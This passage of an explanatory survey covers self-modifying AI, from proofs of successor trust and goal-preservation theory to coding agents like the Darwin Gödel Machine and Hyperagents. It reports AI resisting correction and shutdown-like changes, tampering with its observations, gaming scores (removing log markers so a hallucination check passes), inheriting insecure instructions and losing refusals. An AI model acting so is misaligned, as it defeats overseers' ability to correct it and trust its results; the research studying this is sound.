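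Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical constructions that avoid this loss, but they considered the underlying puzzle only partly solved and their extension to agents that reason with probabilities very crude. In 2015, Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar used a theorem prover, a program that checks formal proofs, to implement a related technique called model polymorphism. Roughly, it leaves the number of remaining layers unspecified, so every generation can use the same system. The technique requires an infinite series of assumptions about extremely large sets, none of which the usual axioms of mathematics can prove.

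A robot that trusts its own proofs too much can also postpone a job for ever. Suppose it must turn off the gas eventually, but can do so at any time. Today it reasons that tomorrow it will either turn off the gas or postpone the job, and that it will postpone only if it has proved that the gas will eventually be off. It trusts tomorrow's proof, so it concludes that the gas will eventually be off and postpones the job. It reasons the same way every day, and the gas stays on. Fallenstein and Soares discuss this "procrastination paradox" as a warning against simply adding a rule that the robot should trust its own proofs.

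*Logical Induction*, a 2016 paper by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. The algorithm treats these probabilities as market prices and sets them so that no trader using an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Over time, it comes to rely on its future probabilities. Roughly, if it learns that it will later give a statement a probability above 80%, it gives the statement a probability of at least about 80% now. It also becomes confident that its axioms will not produce a contradiction within any number of steps that it can compute.

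This comes close to what step 2 requires, and Löb's theorem does not rule it out because the algorithm does not prove its own reliability. But the guarantees hold only in the long run, and the algorithm needs far too much computing power for practical use. The guarantees also concern the algorithm's beliefs about statements, so a robot choosing a successor would still need a rule for turning those beliefs into decisions.

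### Whether practical systems need a proof

Many researchers would reply that no useful robot will ever need proof that a change to its program is an improvement before making it. People rely on arithmetic without having proved it consistent, and engineers routinely replace software after testing the new version. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, calls the exhaustive search for provably better programs infeasible in practice. He also reports Eric Nivel and Kristinn Thórisson's view that programs can learn how to reprogram themselves only by experiment. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent, rewrites itself as Schmidhuber proposed, but it tests its changes instead of proving that they are improvements.

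The objection is right about how people build such systems, and Fallenstein and Soares do not expect practical systems to work by pure logic. They use logic as a simplified model in which it is clear what a justified belief would be. If no one can satisfactorily explain, even in this model, why a system should trust its successor, then people who build practical systems cannot explain it either. They may still have good evidence from tests, which will be enough for most purposes.

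A long series of changes exposes the weakness of tests. If each of 1,000 rewrites independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing lasting harm, the chance that none of them does is about 37%. To be 95% confident that the risk from a single rewrite is below 1 in 1,000, a tester would need about 3,000 independent trials without a failure. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) adds that a change to the improvement process may invalidate earlier checks. A household robot that passed 3,000 trials under one change rule might therefore need new trials after replacing that rule.

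## Agents that could rewrite their own utility function

A Gödel machine evaluates any new utility function by the old one because Schmidhuber wrote that condition into its design. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Omohundro argues that almost any sufficiently advanced system would protect its utility function, even if no one designed it to. He calls such tendencies "drives" and expects them to appear unless someone deliberately counteracts them.

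### Why a system would protect its goals

In a 2008 talk about the paper, transcribed in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro starts with a system that takes whatever actions are most likely to achieve its goal, which can include changing its own software. A faster algorithm would help it for the rest of its existence, so it has a strong reason to improve itself. By the same reasoning, changing its goal would do lasting damage, as judged by its current goal. In Omohundro's example, a book-loving agent that adopted the goal of burning books at an arsonist's suggestion would then work against everything it had valued.

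Suppose the household robot values a tidy living room and considers an edit that would make it value a messy one. It predicts that the room would be messy after the edit. That outcome is bad by its present goal, so it gives the edit a low score. The edited robot would give the mess a high score, but this doesn't count in the edit's favour, because the robot's present goal is a tidy room, not a high score.

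To check edits in this way, a system needs a good model of itself and a clear statement of its goals. Omohundro therefore expects it to turn goals implicit in its code into an explicit utility function. He also doubts that forbidding self-modification would work. A system that cannot edit its own code might build a second machine to run the changed program, or add a new layer of software on top of the locked code and edit that layer.

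Omohundro allows three exceptions, which arise because the utility function is physically stored in the machine. A utility function might refer to itself, for example by rewarding the machine for time in which the stored function has the value zero. A very large function might take up so much storage that the machine deletes parts it never expects to use. And in a conflict, a machine might add a desire for costly revenge and show it to its opponents to deter them.

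### Three ways to score a rewrite

The argument assumes that the system scores its future in a particular way. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows what happens if it does not. At each step, the paper's agent chooses an action in the world and the utility function it will have at the next step. In a second version, it chooses its next policy directly. Each step brings a utility between 0 and 1, and a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 makes later steps count for less. The discounted total cannot exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 if $\gamma$ is 0.9.

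To score a possible future, the agent has to settle which utility function to apply and which policy will be choosing its actions by then. Everitt and colleagues define three agents that settle this differently:

- A hedonistic agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have at that step.
- An ignorant agent scores the future by its present utility function, but assumes that its present policy will go on choosing its actions whatever it rewrites.
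- A realistic agent scores the future by its present utility function and predicts what it will actually do after the rewrite.

In symbols, the value of an action at time $t$ is

$$Q^{\text{hedonistic}} = E_{\text{same}}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_{k+1}\Big]$$

$$Q^{\text{ignorant}} = E_{\text{same}}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_{t}\Big]$$

$$Q^{\text{realistic}} = E_{\text{new}}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_{t}\Big]$$

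Here $E_{\text{same}}$ is an average over futures in which the agent keeps its present policy, and $E_{\text{new}}$ is an average over futures in which each rewritten policy takes effect. The hedonistic agent behaves the same way with either average.

Suppose a robot's utility function gives it one point for every cup it washes. Tonight it can keep that function and wash 10 cups tomorrow, or replace the function with one that gives 100 points whatever happens. The rewrite takes no time, but afterwards washing doesn't affect the robot's points, so we assume it washes nothing. Dividing all the points by 100 puts them on the scale from 0 to 1.

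| Agent | Score for leaving the function alone | Score for rewriting it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 10 | 100 | Rewrites |
| Ignorant | 10 | 10 | Either |
| Realistic | 10 | 0 | Leaves it alone |

The ignorant robot still cares about cups, but it expects to wash 10 tomorrow whether or not it rewrites its utility function. It is therefore indifferent to rewriting the function and may do so by accident. The realistic robot predicts that rewriting the function would leave the cups dirty.

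Everitt and colleagues prove a theorem for each agent. For the hedonistic agent, switching to a utility function that always gives 1 is optimal, because the total then reaches its maximum of $1/(1-\gamma)$. For the ignorant agent, self-modification never changes the score, so an optimal policy may include any modification, even one that damages the agent. For the realistic agent, if the first policy is optimal, every later policy chooses actions that are just as good according to the first utility function.

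The proof for the realistic agent goes one step at a time. Suppose the agent has chosen well so far and considers a new policy that would respond badly to some observation. The agent gives every observation at least a small probability, so the bad response lowers the new policy's expected score below that of the current policy. The agent always chooses the policy with the highest expected score, so it rejects the new one.

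Everitt and colleagues admit it is nearly a tautology that realistic agents do well by their first utility function, since they maximise it. Their theorem still improves on an earlier result by Bill Hibbard, who showed that at least one optimal policy does not modify itself. Hibbard's result also holds for the ignorant agent, so it offers little protection. The new theorem covers every optimal policy, however the agent chooses between options with equal scores.

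### What the theorem assumes

The theorem for the realistic agent depends on several assumptions:

- The agent always finds the action with the highest expected score.
- It knows how each rewrite will affect its later behaviour.
- Its utility function and its beliefs about the world take no account of rewrites as such. If two histories differ only in what the agent changed inside itself, it gives them the same utility and expects the same observations to follow.
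- Nobody else rewrites the agent.
- Utility is a discounted sum of amounts between 0 and 1.

Everitt and colleagues also let the agent make any rewrite at any time. This makes the result stronger, since a more restricted agent would have fewer ways to go wrong.

All three of Omohundro's exceptions violate the assumption about rewrites. A utility function that refers to itself can assign utility to the rewrite itself, deleting part of a function frees storage, and a display of vengefulness changes how opponents behave. These exceptions may be odd for a chess program, but people can inspect a robot that lives in their home. If the owner plans to sell any robot that ranks speed above quiet, a robot with that ranking has a reason to change it, because by its present standards, tidying the house slowly is better than being sold and not tidying it at all.

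LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes a more extreme case, in which an agent can get a very high reward only by turning itself into a simpleton that can do nothing except some default action. A utility maximiser accepts. With a discount factor of 0.9 a day, the cup robot's whole future at 10 cups a day is worth 100 points to it. If its utility function also counted cups that other people wash, and a neighbour credibly promised to wash 1,000 tonight if the robot disabled itself for good, it would do so, because it values washed cups over preserving its own code. If the promise were false, the robot could do nothing about it afterwards.

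Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent can also cause problems for its designers. If the designers gave it the wrong utility function, it will resist correction. If they meant it to learn a better function over time, it will have an incentive to rewrite itself so that it stops learning. It may also remove a rule that makes it explore at random, because exploring usually lowers its expected utility.

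This creates a difficulty for Sloman's design. Suppose the household robot is realistic and its utility function is the comparator, with weights of 9 for speed and 4 for quiet. It can foresee that frowns will raise the weight on quiet and make it tidy more slowly. That is a loss by its present weights, so it should disconnect the frown detector. A robot whose comparator changes with experience therefore cannot be a realistic agent with that comparator as its utility function. It could be a realistic agent with a more lasting utility function, such as its owner's approval, and treat the two weights as a means to that end. It would then allow the weights to change but protect the utility function.

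### A photograph of clean cups

The realistic cup robot does not change its utility function, but it counts cups with a camera. If its utility function depends only on the camera's images, the robot could hang a photograph of clean cups in front of the lens. Everitt and colleagues note that their theorem does not rule this out, because it covers changes to the utility function, not to the observations that go into it.

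Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring examined both kinds of tampering in two 2011 papers. In one, an agent could modify its own code, including in ways that left it unable to pursue its utility function. They called such an agent mortal. The other paper, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, added a "delusion box", which stands for any means by which an agent can alter its observations before it receives them.

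They argue that three of four idealised agents would use the box. An agent that maximises reward would set its reward to 1, one that seeks a particular observation would feed itself that observation, and one that tries to predict its observations would feed itself predictable ones. Only an agent that seeks knowledge would avoid relying on the box, because it learns little from observations it has written itself.

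The reward-maximising agent does not need to be certain that the box exists. If it expects an average reward of $\bar r$ without the box, it will use the box at the latest when its probability that there is one exceeds

$$\frac{1}{2 - \bar r}$$

For an average reward of 0.5, this is two thirds.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and write the agent's code. In a simplified case where the agent's program could only be the original or a simpleton, the best reward-maximising agent acted exactly like one whose only aim was to keep its program intact. The box guarantees full reward for as long as the program lasts, so the agent only needs to preserve the program. Everitt and colleagues raise the same concern about hedonistic agents, which might care only about surviving once they had rewritten their utility functions. These agents are idealised and need unlimited computing power, and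 Ring and Orseau support many of their claims with informal arguments instead of full proofs.

Omohundro thinks designers can avoid the problem by defining utility in terms of the world. A chess robot whose utility is the number in a register that counts its wins can increase that number directly, but doing so would achieve nothing if its utility depended on actually winning games. Yampolskiy's 2014 survey, *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, nevertheless concludes that the problem remains unsolved for self-improving machines above a certain level of ability, although many people believe such machines would choose not to cheat. Omohundro is right about the ideal case, but in practice the robot has to work out from its sensors how many cups it has washed, and changing that calculation could have the same effect as the photograph.

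### Small mistakes that grow

*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) drops the assumption that the agent always finds the best action. Its agent may choose any option whose expected score is within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of the best.

Suppose the cup robot now gets 1 point for each day it washes the cups, its discount factor is 0.9 a day and its margin of error is 0.01. A perfect future is worth 10 points. Tonight the robot could install a policy that washes the cups for 66 days and then never again. After those 66 days, it will have lost a future worth 10 points. Discounted to tonight, that loss is only $10 \times 0.9^{66}$, or just under 0.01. This is within the margin, so the robot may install the policy.

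In general, the expected loss at step $t$, compared with keeping the first policy, can be as high as

$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

In the example, the limit on the robot's shortfall is 0.01 at the start, about 0.1 after 22 days, about 1 after 44 days and the full 10 after 66. A robot that discounts the future more heavily can deteriorate sooner. With a discount factor of 0.5, it could lose everything after 8 days, and with 0.99 only after 917. According to Tětek and colleagues, a robot with the same margin but no ability to modify itself would never fall more than 0.01 short.

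The paper also covers agents that always choose the action they judge best but have the wrong utility function, beliefs about the world or discount factor. The table uses an error of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.9, with $k = -1/\log_2 \gamma$. In the last row, the correct discount factor is $\gamma_* = 0.99$, so a perfect future is worth 100 points.

| Imperfection | Limit on the loss | In the example | Grows over time |
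|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of actions | $\min(\varepsilon/\gamma^{t-1},\ 1/(1-\gamma))$ | From 0.01 to 10 of 10 | Yes |
| Utility function | $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ | 0.2 of 10 | No |
| Beliefs about the world | $2/(1-\gamma) - 2/(1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon))$ | About 1.7 of 10 | No |
| Discount factor | About $(2\gamma_*^{k} - 1)/(1-\gamma_*)$ | About 87 of 100 | No |

The last three losses stay constant because these agents resist having their mistakes corrected. A robot that wrongly counts saucers as cups will expect any correction to make things worse, so it will keep making the mistake. A constant loss can still be very large from the start, as the last row shows.

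In this model, an agent's beliefs cover only how the environment responds to it. So if a robot misjudges how an edit will change its own behaviour, that mistake counts as an error in choosing actions, the kind of error that can grow. Such a misjudgement seems the most likely mistake for a robot that edits its own code.

These are all worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that a typical agent would do so badly. Their model includes no people who could notice the dirty cups and intervene. The agent also does not explicitly know that it makes mistakes, so it cannot decide to be more cautious about rewriting itself. If its discount factor matched how much people care about later days, they would lose almost nothing under the policy that stops after 66 days. The deterioration matters if people care about later days as much as earlier ones and used a discount factor only to keep the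 calculation manageable, which Tětek and colleagues think is more likely.

### Four routes to a changed goal

An agent that never edits its utility function can still change what it pursues. *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, a 2018 book chapter by Herd, Read and colleagues, describes four ways this can happen. Two are by-products of learning. In motivation drift, the agent comes to value new things, the way people learn to like mushrooms. The household robot might come to value silence for its own sake because silence has so often meant no frowns. In representation drift, the goal's wording stays the same but the agent's concepts change. A person might decide that cows are pets and deserve the same protection, and a robot told to wash the cups might start counting the owner's sports trophies as cups and wash them too.

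The other two are deliberate. One is motivation hacking, which the hedonistic cup robot does when it gives itself 100 points for everything. The other is representation hacking, in which the agent changes its picture of the world so that its goals appear to be met. Herd and colleagues imagine an agent that values fluffy bunnies and simulates them to avoid the work of looking after real ones.

Measures against one of these problems can make another worse. Fixed goals prevent motivation drift, but the agent's behavior then depends heavily on how it interprets them. An agent with the fixed goal of making people happy might start by treating them kindly and later conclude that forcing heroin on them works better. People have some protection against this because they come to value the means as well as the end. Someone who helps the poor for religious reasons may keep helping after losing their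 faith. An agent that can acquire values in this way is less vulnerable to representation drift, but its motivations can drift again. It is also more likely to be satisfied with a simulation, since an agent that values real bunnies could come to value anything that resembles them.

Herd and colleagues accept the logic of the realistic agent but are not entirely convinced it would work in practice. Scoring every action by its predicted effect on the world takes a lot of computing, and people seem to do it for only some of their decisions. For the rest, they rely on learned associations, which require much less computing. As a compromise, an agent could choose its thoughts by association and make full predictions only for its actions, including any change to its own motivation.

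Herd and colleagues also point out that people value vague things such as new pleasures. Someone with that value would find a machine that produces endless bliss attractive before ever using it. The theorem does not exclude this. A realistic agent whose present utility function favours new sources of reward will want them too. Herd and colleagues reached these conclusions by argument, without experiments, so it is unknown how much one measure worsens another in a working robot.

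### Whether there is one function to protect

Sloman's robot has many motives and no overall utility function, so it is not obvious what it would protect from change. Herd and colleagues describe a proposal by Richard Loosemore in which having many sources of motivation is an advantage. A very large number of concepts would each carry some motivational weight, and together they would keep the system steady if learning distorted one of them. If a robot had a hundred separate considerations about its owner's welfare and misunderstood what a smile means, the other ninety-nine would still count against giving the owner heroin.

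Omohundro replies that a system without a consistent utility function will waste resources. Suppose the household robot prefers tidying the shed to tidying the garage, the garage to the porch, and the porch to the shed. It will always prefer to be somewhere else, so it will travel in circles until its battery is flat. Other agents can also exploit it by charging a small fee for each move. Omohundro expects a self-improving machine to look for such weaknesses and remove them before others exploit them, until it behaves as if it had a single utility function.

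This is a good argument against circular preferences, but a robot's preferences can also have gaps. Beaudoin and Sloman allow two goals to remain unranked, and a robot built this way need not have circular preferences. Someone might still persuade it to swap a tidy shed for an unranked alternative, then swap that for a slightly less tidy shed, but it could prevent this with a rule against accepting anything worse than what it has already given up. The forum post *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful* doubts that utility functions are a useful way to describe people, but recommends them for designing an AI because they make it predictable. That gives designers a reason to build in a utility function, but it does not show that a machine without one would acquire one.

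A robot can protect its goals without a complete utility function. It only has to compare the likely results of an edit with the results of leaving itself alone, using whatever comparator it has at the time, and it can reject any edit whose results rank lower. But if it has no ranking between quiet mornings and finished chores, it has no reason to reject an edit that trades one for the other. Such a robot may protect some of its goals while others change freely.

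### Where reflection leads

*Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that even a machine intelligent enough to work out what its makers intended would not correct its goals accordingly, because it has only its present preferences to guide the correction. People know that evolution shaped them to spread their genes, but few of them spend their lives at sperm or egg donor clinics. Similarly, a machine that wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall will conclude that keeping this goal helps it get them baked. It would correct a false belief about biology, since accurate beliefs help with almost any goal, but it has no such reason to change the goal itself.

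So far this agrees with Omohundro, but the supplement differs on what might happen before a machine's preferences settle. A robot might have an impulse of curiosity, like the one that makes it roll balls down planks. If the robot doesn't value that impulse for its own sake, it may replace it with a calculation of what each piece of information is worth. The rolling would then stop, although neither the designers nor the robot set out to end it. Small accidents might also have large effects. Yudkowsky and Soares know several adults who trace their personal philosophy to a single thought they had at around five to seven years old, and who doubt they would have had it on another day.

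The evidence is mostly analogy with people, whose values change in ways that simple theories of utility do not describe. It shows that reflection could lead a robot to goals its makers did not intend, but not how often this would happen. The same reasoning would also protect good preferences, since a robot that started with a stable wish to accept its owner's corrections would judge edits by that wish and keep it. The outcome therefore depends largely on what the robot values when it first becomes able to edit itself.

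In *Saving Machines From Themselves*, the philosopher Peter Suber (2002) expects machines to be able to change their own code with perfect precision long before they understand which changes would have the effects they want. A machine might easily find out how to enlarge its memory, but it would need a lot of trial and error to become funnier. Suppose it edits itself in pursuit of desire A, and a side effect is that it now desires B. It then edits itself in pursuit of B and ends up desiring C. Suber calls this "desire surfing", and he sees no reason why it should ever stop or why each new desire should be acceptable by earlier standards. A realistic agent would refuse the first edit if it could foresee the side effect, but Suber's machine cannot foresee it.

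A machine might try to guard against this with desires about its own desires. An alcoholic may want to drink and also want to lose the craving, but often lacks the willpower to act on the second desire. A machine that knew which lines of code to change would not need willpower, but it would make the change only if its wish to reform was stronger than its craving. If the craving was stronger, it might delete the wish to reform instead. Suber concludes that self-modification favours whichever desire is stronger, so the ability to edit its desires is not enough to make a machine act on its better intentions.

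It could also keep a back-up of its old self, or give each edit a time limit after which the old code returns. Suber's main concern is ethical. He imagines machines that are persons, and thinks that restoring one against its will would be like "deprogramming" a Methodist who had become a Muslim, unless the machine had agreed beforehand. He does not extend this protection to machines that are much less like persons, and he thinks the easy way to protect passengers on an aeroplane flown by a machine is to make the machine incapable of modifying itself. A time limit on a household robot's edits will work only if the robot cannot edit the timer. Otherwise, a version that prefers its new desires could delete the timer before the old code returned.

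## Coding agents that rewrite their own code

The machines in the last section were idealised or imaginary, but since 2023 researchers have built coding agents that edit their own code. A coding agent calls a language model to read, write and run code. The recent ones work in a loop in which a language model proposes an edit to the agent's program, tests score the edited version, and an archive stores it as a starting point for later edits. The edits usually change the program around the language model, such as its prompts, its tools and the order of its steps, and leave the model itself unchanged.

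### An improver applied to itself

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, built an early version without an archive. Their program, the improver, takes a piece of code and a way of scoring it. It asks a language model for several better versions and returns the one with the highest score. An improver is also a piece of code, so it can take itself as input. Its own score $\hat{u}$ is the average score of the programs it produces on a set of tasks. If $L$ is the language model, each round turns one improver into the next:

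$$I_t = I_{t-1}(\hat{u},\, I_{t-1},\, L)$$

The main task was to predict the labels of new ten-bit strings from labelled examples, some of them wrong. A label tells whether a hidden subset of the string's bits contains an odd number of ones. Average results rose over the first few rounds with GPT-4 as the language model but fell with the weaker GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, so applying an improver to itself can also make it worse. After four rounds, one of the better GPT-4 improvers beat the original improver by 1.5 to 54 percentage points on five tasks not used in those rounds.

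Zelikman and colleagues first put limits on the improver's budget, such as its running time, in the improver's own prompt. Later versions of the improver dropped these limits and tried to game the score, so the researchers moved the limits into the description of the scoring function, outside the code that the improver was rewriting.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, added the archive. Their system relies on tests rather than the proofs required by the original Gödel machine, because most changes to a coding agent can't be proven useful. A new testing tool, for example, might help one language model but hinder another.

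The system starts with a single agent that has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting whole files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picks a parent from its archive of agents. A separate language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement, worded like a request to a software engineer. The parent makes this change to its own code, which produces a new agent. The new agent then tries ten programming tasks, and if it can still edit code, it joins the archive and goes on to harder testing.

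The choice of parent depends on two numbers: $\alpha$, the share of test tasks the agent solved, and $n$, how many of its children can still edit code. Each agent gets a weight

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(\alpha - 0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1 + n}$$

and the system picks parents with probabilities in proportion to these weights. Suppose the archive holds three agents.

| Agent | Share of tasks solved | Working children | Weight | Chance of being the parent |
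|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 4 | 0.10 | 24% |
| B | 40% | 0 | 0.27 | 65% |
| C | 20% | 0 | 0.05 | 11% |

The system picks A, the best agent, only about a quarter of the time, because A already has four working children. Even C has a chance of being picked. This mattered in practice, because the best agent's ancestors included two versions that scored lower than their parents. The success-story algorithm, which undoes changes that lower the rate of reward, might have removed both.

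Many of the successful edits were ordinary. One let the agent replace a single passage in a file instead of having to overwrite the whole file. Others had the agent attempt a task several times and use another language model call to choose the best attempt.

### How much came from self-modification

Zhang and colleagues tested the system on SWE-bench Verified, a set of problems from real Python projects, and on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. They also tested three reduced versions. In the first, the original agent made every edit, so later agents got better at the tasks but never did the editing. The second always chose the best agent as the parent. The third had no archive and kept only the latest working agent.

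| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

On SWE-bench Verified, agents with a fixed editor still achieved 19 of the 30 points gained. The other 11 points are the evidence that improved agents were also better at making improvements. Removing the archive reduced the gain much more than using a fixed editor did, because all later edits then had to build on any bad one.

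The 11 points may overstate the benefit because the two runs had different budgets. A full run of 80 rounds on SWE-bench Verified took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while 80 rounds with the fixed editor cost about $10,000. Nobody has shown what the fixed editor would have achieved with another $12,000. The full system's result does seem stable, at least on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

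The improvements carried over to other language models to very different degrees. When Zhang and colleagues replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench problems and the best evolved agent solved 59.5%. But the best agent from the Polyglot run, which had evolved with o3-mini, gained little more than one point with either Claude model. Zhang and colleagues present both results as evidence that the improvements are general, but the second gives that claim little support.

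The SWE-bench scores now call for caution. Zhang and colleagues chose SWE-bench Verified because people had filtered out the unsolvable problems. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that it had audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. Leading models had also seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026.

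The comparison between versions is more reliable than the scores themselves, because all the versions had the same language model and tests. Some edits could still have succeeded by suiting a faulty test. The model that proposed improvements could also see the benchmark's private tests, although the agents could not, but Zhang and colleagues inspected the code and found no hard-coded answers. The best evidence that the agents really improved is that the one evolved on SWE-bench Verified solved 28.9% of Polyglot, which it had never practised on, while the starting agent solved 14.2%.

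### A perfect score from a disabled check

Zhang and colleagues also tried to use the system to fix a fault. When its input was very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote that it had run tests and listed passing results, although it had not used any tool. To detect this, the agent's program added special markers to the log whenever the model used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's ordinary text, the model must have been imitating a tool call.

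Each agent could score up to 2 points on each of three tasks, and its scores were averaged. It got the first point if the log had no false claims, and could get the second only if it also used tools in every call to the model. Zhang and colleagues told the agents not to change the markers and hid the checking code from them.

In a run of 150 rounds, one variant scored 1.67 by finding false claims and deleting them from the text. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two edits by removing the markers from the log. The model then had no markers to copy, so the check found none, but the model could still make false claims.

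The checking code worked as written but, like Eurisko's measure of worth, it relied on a record that the system could alter. Both an evaluator's code and its evidence need protection. Here, a program outside the agent could have recorded each tool call. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving future systems an unmodifiable part that can evaluate the rest and halt it, but that part would need its own source of evidence.

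Searching through many variants makes such failures more likely. If each edit had a 1% chance of disabling a check, the chance that at least one of 150 independent edits would do so is about 78%. A search that favours high scores will then tend to build on that edit. Hiding the check helped somewhat, as Zhang and colleagues saw less of this behaviour when agents could not read the checking code. But in this run an agent that had not solved the problem got the highest score, and the reason was visible only in its code.

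### Making the improvement procedure editable

The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine edit their own code, but they cannot change the human-written procedure for choosing what to edit. This is less of a limitation in coding than in other fields, because an agent that gets better at programming also gets better at making changes to its own program. Getting better at writing poetry, for example, probably would not help an agent do that.

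In *Hyperagents*, a later project with the same lead author, Zhang and colleagues made this procedure editable. Its meta agent can change both itself and the task agent, which does the work. The meta agent starts with only a tool for running commands, a tool for editing files, the results of earlier tests and the number of rounds left.

On Polyglot, the new system improved about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine had. The more interesting tests were outside coding. In one, the agent read a research paper and predicted whether a conference had accepted it. In the other, it wrote a reward function for training a simulated four-legged robot. The agents practised by writing rewards for walking forward, and in the final test they had to write one that would make the robot raise its body as high as possible.

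| System | Predicting acceptance | Designing rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| The same, with its procedure adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

These scores are medians of five runs. The starting agent scored 0.0 on yes-or-no questions, much worse than guessing, because it gave its answers in the wrong format. So part of the rise to 0.710 came from learning to use the right format.

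Hyperagents did significantly better than the versions with a fixed meta agent or no archive. Its lead over the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine was not statistically significant, so the editable procedure roughly matched one that people had tuned for each task. Rewards from Hyperagents almost always made the robot jump, while those from the hand-adapted system often left it standing as tall as it could. These tests were all in simulation, and Luo and colleagues point out that every attempt on hardware also takes up robot time and causes wear.

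### Whether a better procedure helps with a new task

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the meta agents had learned something general by moving them to a new task, grading solutions to International Mathematical Olympiad problems. They froze each meta agent and let it produce up to 50 new task agents, so the result measured how good it already was at improving other agents.

| What came from the earlier tasks | Median gain | 95% confidence interval |
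|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.130 |
| The task agent only | 0.100 | 0.0 to 0.560 |
| The meta agent only | 0.620 | 0.550 to 0.660 |
| Both | 0.630 | 0.540 to 0.630 |

Almost all of the benefit came from the meta agent. Meta agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine produced no improvement on the same task. These results are direct evidence that a program can improve its change rule in a way that helps with a new task.

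The successful meta agents had added some features that would be useful for almost any task. They recorded every version's score, checked whether scores were rising, and kept notes. In one note, a meta agent wrote that one version judged papers most accurately but too harshly, that another was better balanced, and that the next should combine the two.

The size of the gain is harder to interpret. The starting graders also scored 0.0 because their answers were in the wrong format, so the meta agents may have carried over an ability to fix formats along with deeper skills. A run that began with ProofAutoGrader, a working human-designed grader, gives a better measure. After 200 rounds with a transferred meta agent, accuracy on the full set of problems rose from 0.561 to 0.601.

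The head start also seemed to matter less over time. After 200 rounds in which the meta agents could keep changing, runs with transferred agents reached 0.640 and runs that began from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. So an improved procedure helped at the beginning, but the experiment did not show that improvements build on one another at an increasing rate. Zhang and colleagues say the same, and describe self-accelerating improvement as a long-term aim.

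An agent's own test score may not reflect how well its descendants will perform. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes a related system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which therefore guides its search with a measure that covers an agent's clade (the agent and all its descendants). This comes closer to judging a rule for making changes by its consequences, but the search has to produce some descendants before that judgment is possible.

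### What happens to safety over many revisions

An edit that raises an agent's score can also make the agent less safe, and later versions can inherit the fault. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment in which Roesner and Kohno gave Hyperagents tasks that involved self-signed certificates, which websites issue for themselves and which normal security checks reject. The meta agent added a standing instruction to skip the checks. Its successors inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks, even after further rounds on a clean set of tasks. Skipping the checks had helped with the first tasks, and apparently nothing in the clean tasks penalised it.

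In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked for such changes in agents that revise their memory, language model, tools or workflow. Changes to memory reduced refusals the most. A coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds solving ordinary programming problems and summarising the strategies that had worked. It refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code beforehand, but only 54.4% with the summaries in its prompt. The share of requests that produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. When the researchers told the agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself, refusals rose only to 66.9%.

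Changing the workflow had a similar effect on another agent, whose refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. In a 20-round search, the agent solved more programming tasks when it made three separate attempts and then combined them or chose among them. When a request was harmful, the last step of this safe-looking workflow tended to pick the most detailed answer, which was also the most harmful.

Models that trained on tasks they had generated became less safe gradually, over 200 steps. In a simulated customer-service agent, the change was sudden. The agent behaved steadily for 50 rounds, and a safety test at that point would not have predicted the change. It then granted an unreasonable refund and got a high rating for it. By round 60 it had learned that refunds earn high ratings, and its rate of unsafe answers jumped.

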